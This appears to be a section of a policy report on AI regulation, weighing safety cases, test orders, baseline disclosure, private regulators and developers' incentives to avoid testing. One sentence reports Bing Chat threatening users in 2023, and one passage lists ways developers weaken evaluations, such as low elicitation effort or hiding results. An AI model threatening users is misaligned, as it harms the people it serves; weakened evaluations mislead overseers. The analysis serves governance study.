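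*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one company a score of 10% for proof that its safeguards were sufficient, even though the company's own framework accepted that it needed such proof before deployment. *Safety Features for a Centralised AGI Project* (2025) favours requiring a safety case at each stage of development, but says that nobody can yet write a full one for models much more advanced than today's, so it expects that developers would have to pause. A regulator that would not accept long pauses would be under pressure to approve weak safety cases, so the argument for requiring approval depends heavily on better tests.

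### Authorities should show concern before imposing costs

In 2024 Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a California bill that would have made the largest developers submit plans for preventing catastrophic harm. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) collects several arguments from that period for waiting to regulate. Representative Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress wrote that there was little scientific evidence of advanced models causing mass casualties. Martin Casado, a venture capitalist, wanted new rules only once people understood AI's marginal risk, meaning the danger it adds to that of existing computer systems. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that there is no past data for estimating the chance of a catastrophe.

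Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers took a more qualified position in 2024, saying that risks should meet a high standard of evidence if policymakers pursue "highly committal" policy. This would allow a lower standard of evidence for test orders than for bans.

The case for waiting is partly about cost. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, describe a Texas bill that would have required impact assessments for AI systems that materially affected decisions about employment and other matters. They argue that a small firm might have needed one just to advertise a job on social media, because an algorithm would decide who saw the advertisement. They also object that broad compute thresholds can burden companies well behind the frontier and distract regulators who have few technical staff.

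Ball and Ramakrishnan, however, would regulate companies at the frontier, for example those that spend more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development, whether or not anyone had found a danger in their models. The FRONTIER Act's spending tiers work in a similar way. Ball and Ramakrishnan's argument therefore supports limiting who carries the burden, but it gives little support to placing the burden on officials.

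Casper and colleagues reply that waiting for evidence favours the companies that control it. For example, Microsoft never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Researchers also find some harms hard to measure in a laboratory, and a good safety record can mislead. The space shuttle Challenger flew successfully nine times before it exploded in 1986, and those successes contributed to engineers neglecting safety warnings.

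Calls for more evidence can also be a way to delay regulation, as they were in the debates over tobacco and climate change. S. J. Green, a former head of research at British American Tobacco, later called a demand for scientific proof "always a formula for inaction and delay". Casper and colleagues also criticise the article by Bommasani's group because five of its 17 authors had company ties that it did not disclose.

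Bengio and colleagues support the point about control. Developers know what data they used, what safety problems arose in training and how their models performed in internal tests, but they keep much of this private. Outsiders cannot easily replicate the work, since training a leading model costs hundreds of millions of dollars. The most capable systems may also be available only inside the companies. But Bengio and colleagues also warn that acting on weak evidence can produce ineffective or harmful rules, and they recommend no particular policy. Bommasani and Casper both belonged to the report's writing group, which suggests that they disagree less about the state of the evidence than about what to do until it improves.

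Supporters of waiting can fairly reply that the comparison with tobacco shows that a company can call for evidence in bad faith, not that everyone who does so is wrong, and that an author's business interests do not make an argument wrong. Casper and colleagues themselves accept that limited scientific understanding can be a legitimate reason to postpone rules about what developers may do with their systems. Requiring officials to state their grounds also makes it harder for them to single out a company they dislike, a risk that the June 2026 suspension of Anthropic's models made hard to dismiss.

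The evidence has also changed since 2024, notably with AISI's Zero Energy results and the Hugging Face breach. Neither shows that a catastrophe is likely, but "little evidence of harm" is no longer a good argument against ordering tests for cyberattack abilities, whatever its merits when Lofgren and her colleagues made it.

### Baseline data from everyone, and a low trigger for more

Casper and colleagues distinguish "substantive" rules, which limit what developers can do with their systems, from "process" rules, which govern how they do it. They think a lack of evidence may justify delaying substantive rules but is a reason to adopt process rules at once, because these help to produce the missing evidence. They propose 15 goals, including registering frontier models, assessing their risks, reporting how people use them after release, and protecting whistleblowers. An order to test a model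 is closer to a process rule, while a suspension is clearly substantive.

People who disagree about approval often largely agree on disclosure and reporting. Ball and Ramakrishnan suggest that large developers might have to regularly disclose any major new capabilities or dangerous tendencies they have found, and the tests they used. Carpenter suggests starting with registration and reporting, then using the results to decide whether stricter rules would work. The California working group's report, whose first-named author is Bommasani, recommended mandatory incident reporting.

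Fewer writers discuss the power to order more tests. The Ada Lovelace Institute comes closest, since it wants regulators to have strong powers to require developers to generate evidence, although it would add them to an approval system. Officials would need the power to order tests to follow up on worrying results in baseline data, and they would need the baseline data to avoid recreating the circularity problem.

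The strongest objection is that baseline duties can turn into paperwork. Under REACH, ECHA's software at first accepted files filled with meaningless text, and an AI developer could likewise submit a long report on easy tests. Casper and colleagues expect outside scrutiny to prevent this, because a thin file would look bad if courts could compare it with those of competitors. That would work only if at least some competitors produced good files, so an authority would also have to check quality itself, as ECHA now does.

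Casper and colleagues also underestimate the cost of some of their proposals. They call the downside of registration "practically negligible", which is plausible when the worst outcome is unnecessary paperwork. But they also propose independent risk assessments, and even a basic outside review of a developer might cost several hundred thousand dollars. That is little for a company spending billions on AI but could be a heavy burden for a small one just above a compute threshold.

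#### Private regulators as the judges of concern

Hadfield and Clark (2026) propose in *Regulatory Markets* that licensed private bodies make many of these decisions. A government would set the outcomes it wanted, such as a reasonably low rate of accidents, then license private regulators and audit them against those outcomes. Companies would have to buy regulatory services from one of these regulators. The regulators would compete for customers and could invent new methods, such as automated sampling of a bank's transactions.

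Hadfield and Clark think regulatory markets, in which governments license private regulators to oversee AI companies, would solve two problems. They argue that legislatures are too slow to write detailed technical rules for AI, but that if industry bodies write them, private companies make choices about values that voters should control. The idea dates from a 2019 paper, and the FRONTIER Act's independent verification organizations (IVOs) closely resemble it.

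The government could require a developer to hire a private regulator without showing grounds for concern. The regulator would then decide what data it needed and when something looked suspicious enough for another test. The terms of the licence would matter more than the legal trigger for testing.

As with IVOs, companies would have reason to choose lenient regulators, and the main remedy would be to withdraw those regulators' licences. This works well for frequent harms, such as fraudulent payments, because a lenient regulator's customers would soon have worse records. It works badly for catastrophes, because a strict regulator and a careless one might both have perfect records until the first disaster. The government would have to judge the quality of the regulators' tests instead, which requires much of the technical expertise that the system was meant to spare it from needing. Hadfield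 and Clark acknowledge that regulatory markets will not suit every case. Clark works for Anthropic, which would have to hire a private regulator under this system.

### The incentive not to look

If only a known danger can trigger further tests or restrictions, a developer may gain by not looking for one. Ball and Ramakrishnan make this argument against any law that applies only to models with dangerous properties. They say such a law would give developers "perverse incentives" not to investigate their models, even though the public relies mainly on developers to do so.

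The formula for when a test is worth its cost can be adapted to show how strong the effect could be. As before, p is the chance of danger, s the share of dangerous models that the test catches, and C its cost. Let L be what the developer itself would lose if an undiscovered danger later caused harm, for instance through lawsuits and lost customers. Let K be what the law costs the developer once it finds a danger, through more tests, delay or restrictions. If finding a danger always prevents the harm, testing pays when:

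ps(L − K) > C

Suppose a model has a 2% chance of a serious flaw, and a $1 million test would detect that flaw 60% of the time. An undetected flaw would cost the developer $500 million. If finding the flaw has no legal consequences, the test is worth $6 million to the developer, which will run it. If the legal consequences of finding it would cost the developer $450 million, the test is worth only $600,000, and the developer will not run it. If they would cost more than $500 million, even a free test is not worthwhile for the developer. Harm to other people affects the developer's decision only so far as it increases the developer's own loss.

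The shortage of voluntary tests on new chemicals in the United States fits this model. Casper and colleagues also quote published legal advice warning companies that an engineer's email about a possible defect may help the other side in a lawsuit.

Bengio and colleagues report that several AI developers released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. This counts against the claim that developers will always avoid looking for dangers. But they ran those tests when a worrying result had few legal consequences, and their behaviour might change if a bad result could trigger an expensive order.

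The change might be hard to see, because a developer can run a test without trying hard. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025) lists ways to do this, such as making little effort to draw out a dangerous ability, giving outside testers a weaker version of the model, or leaving out key results. Each reduces s but still leaves a record that someone ran the test.

| Remedy | Effect on a developer that would rather not know | Main weakness |
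|---|---|---|
| Duty to report dangers | It cannot legally hide what it finds | It can still avoid the duty by not looking |
| Mandatory baseline tests | It has to look | It can look without much effort |
| Adverse inference from missing data | Gaps in its evidence count against it | It may suffer for lacking evidence that nobody could produce |

A duty to report may, on its own, further discourage testing, because developers would have to hand over bad results they could once have kept secret. Reports also need someone to receive them. *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (2024) found that there was no clear US government office for voluntary reports of dangerous abilities, and no settled way to resolve disagreements between a company and its outside evaluator about how serious a finding was.

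When baseline tests are mandatory, developers can't choose whether to test, so the law has to focus on how thoroughly they do it. It could set a minimum token budget, for example, since tests with small budgets can miss abilities. *Declare and Justify* (2024) proposes that developers state and justify the assumptions behind their evaluations. A developer that assumed a small budget was enough would have to explain why, and an official could challenge that explanation without having to prove that the model was dangerous.

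With an adverse inference, if a developer could have produced evidence but did not, the authority or court assumes that it would have been unfavourable. American law treats new chemicals in a similar way. A gentler version would treat missing evidence only as grounds for ordering the test, as an ECHA compliance check does. This would remove most of the incentive to avoid testing, because the developer would gain little except time before having to pay for the test and let the authority see the result.

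Some proposals for AI liability would have a similar effect. Casper and colleagues propose comparing competitors' documents in court, which would let a judge notice what a developer had failed to record. *Operational Agency* (2026) argues that AI safety logs and risk assessments create a duty to act on them, and compares this to an old ruling that tugboat operators had to listen for weather warnings once radios were available. But if the duty began only when a developer had written an assessment, the developer could avoid it by writing nothing. The tugboat ruling applied regardless of industry custom, so a court that followed it closely could also hold developers responsible for not using readily available tests.

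An adverse inference is unfair when no adequate test exists, as is often true of the most serious AI risks, so it should apply only to tests that a competent developer could have run. The most useful combination seems to be mandatory baseline tests with a minimum level of effort, a rule that gaps are grounds for a test order, and a duty to report anything else the developer learns. K would still affect how honestly developers filled in the details, which is another reason not to impose restrictions automatically after a bad result.

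### Disagreements about facts and about values

Part of the dispute over the burden of proof is about facts, and better evidence could narrow it.

| Question | Evidence that would favour proof of safety before release | Evidence that would favour waiting for grounds for concern |
|---|---|---|
| How well do tests work? | Tests reliably find abilities that researchers already know a model has | Passing or failing a test says little about harm after release |
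| How hard do developers look? | Outside testers often find serious dangers that developers missed or left out | Outside tests mostly confirm developers' own results |
| What does testing cost? | Reviews finish quickly and smaller firms can afford them | Reviews cause long delays or drive smaller firms out |
| Can society recover from the harm? | A serious incident spreads before anyone can stop it | Developers detect and fix most problems after release |
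| Do officials use their powers fairly? | Officials publish their reasons, and courts uphold them | Officials target companies for political reasons |

The compromise of baseline data with a low trigger would look best if tests were good enough to raise suspicion but too weak to support approval, and if outsiders often found dangers that developers had missed. Most of the available evidence points that way, but it comes from few models and a short period. The independent reviews that Illinois will require from 2028, and any that the AI Office carries out, should provide more evidence on the second and third questions.

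Evidence would help less with other disagreements, such as who should bear the risk while the facts are unknown. If developers must get approval first, they and their customers bear the burden of delay. If the authority has to show grounds for concern first, more of the risk falls on the people a model might harm, many of whom will never have used it. Two people who agree on every probability could still disagree about which rule is fairer, or about how to weigh a small chance of catastrophe against a certain loss of useful products.

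People also disagree about who should carry the burden because they distrust different institutions. Someone who mainly fears government abuse will want officials to prove their case, while someone who mainly fears corporate power will want companies to prove theirs. Evidence of how governments and companies have behaved can change these views, though people often disagree about how much a single episode, such as the June 2026 suspension, proves.

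People also disagree about whether developers should have to explain the benefits of their systems. The AI Now Institute wants them to set out what problems the systems address and what benefits they offer, much as drug companies must show that a medicine works. Those who think companies should be free to sell a product unless it causes harm would reject that duty even if meeting it cost nothing.

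Some disputes that look factual depend on values, because the facts may not be available for a long time. Narayanan and Kapoor say that there is no past data for estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe, and Carpenter agrees that it may be impossible to assign probabilities to such events. But Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that governments should not act on speculative estimates. Carpenter wants regulators to study imagined disasters closely, but not to adopt the strictest rules merely because someone can imagine the worst.
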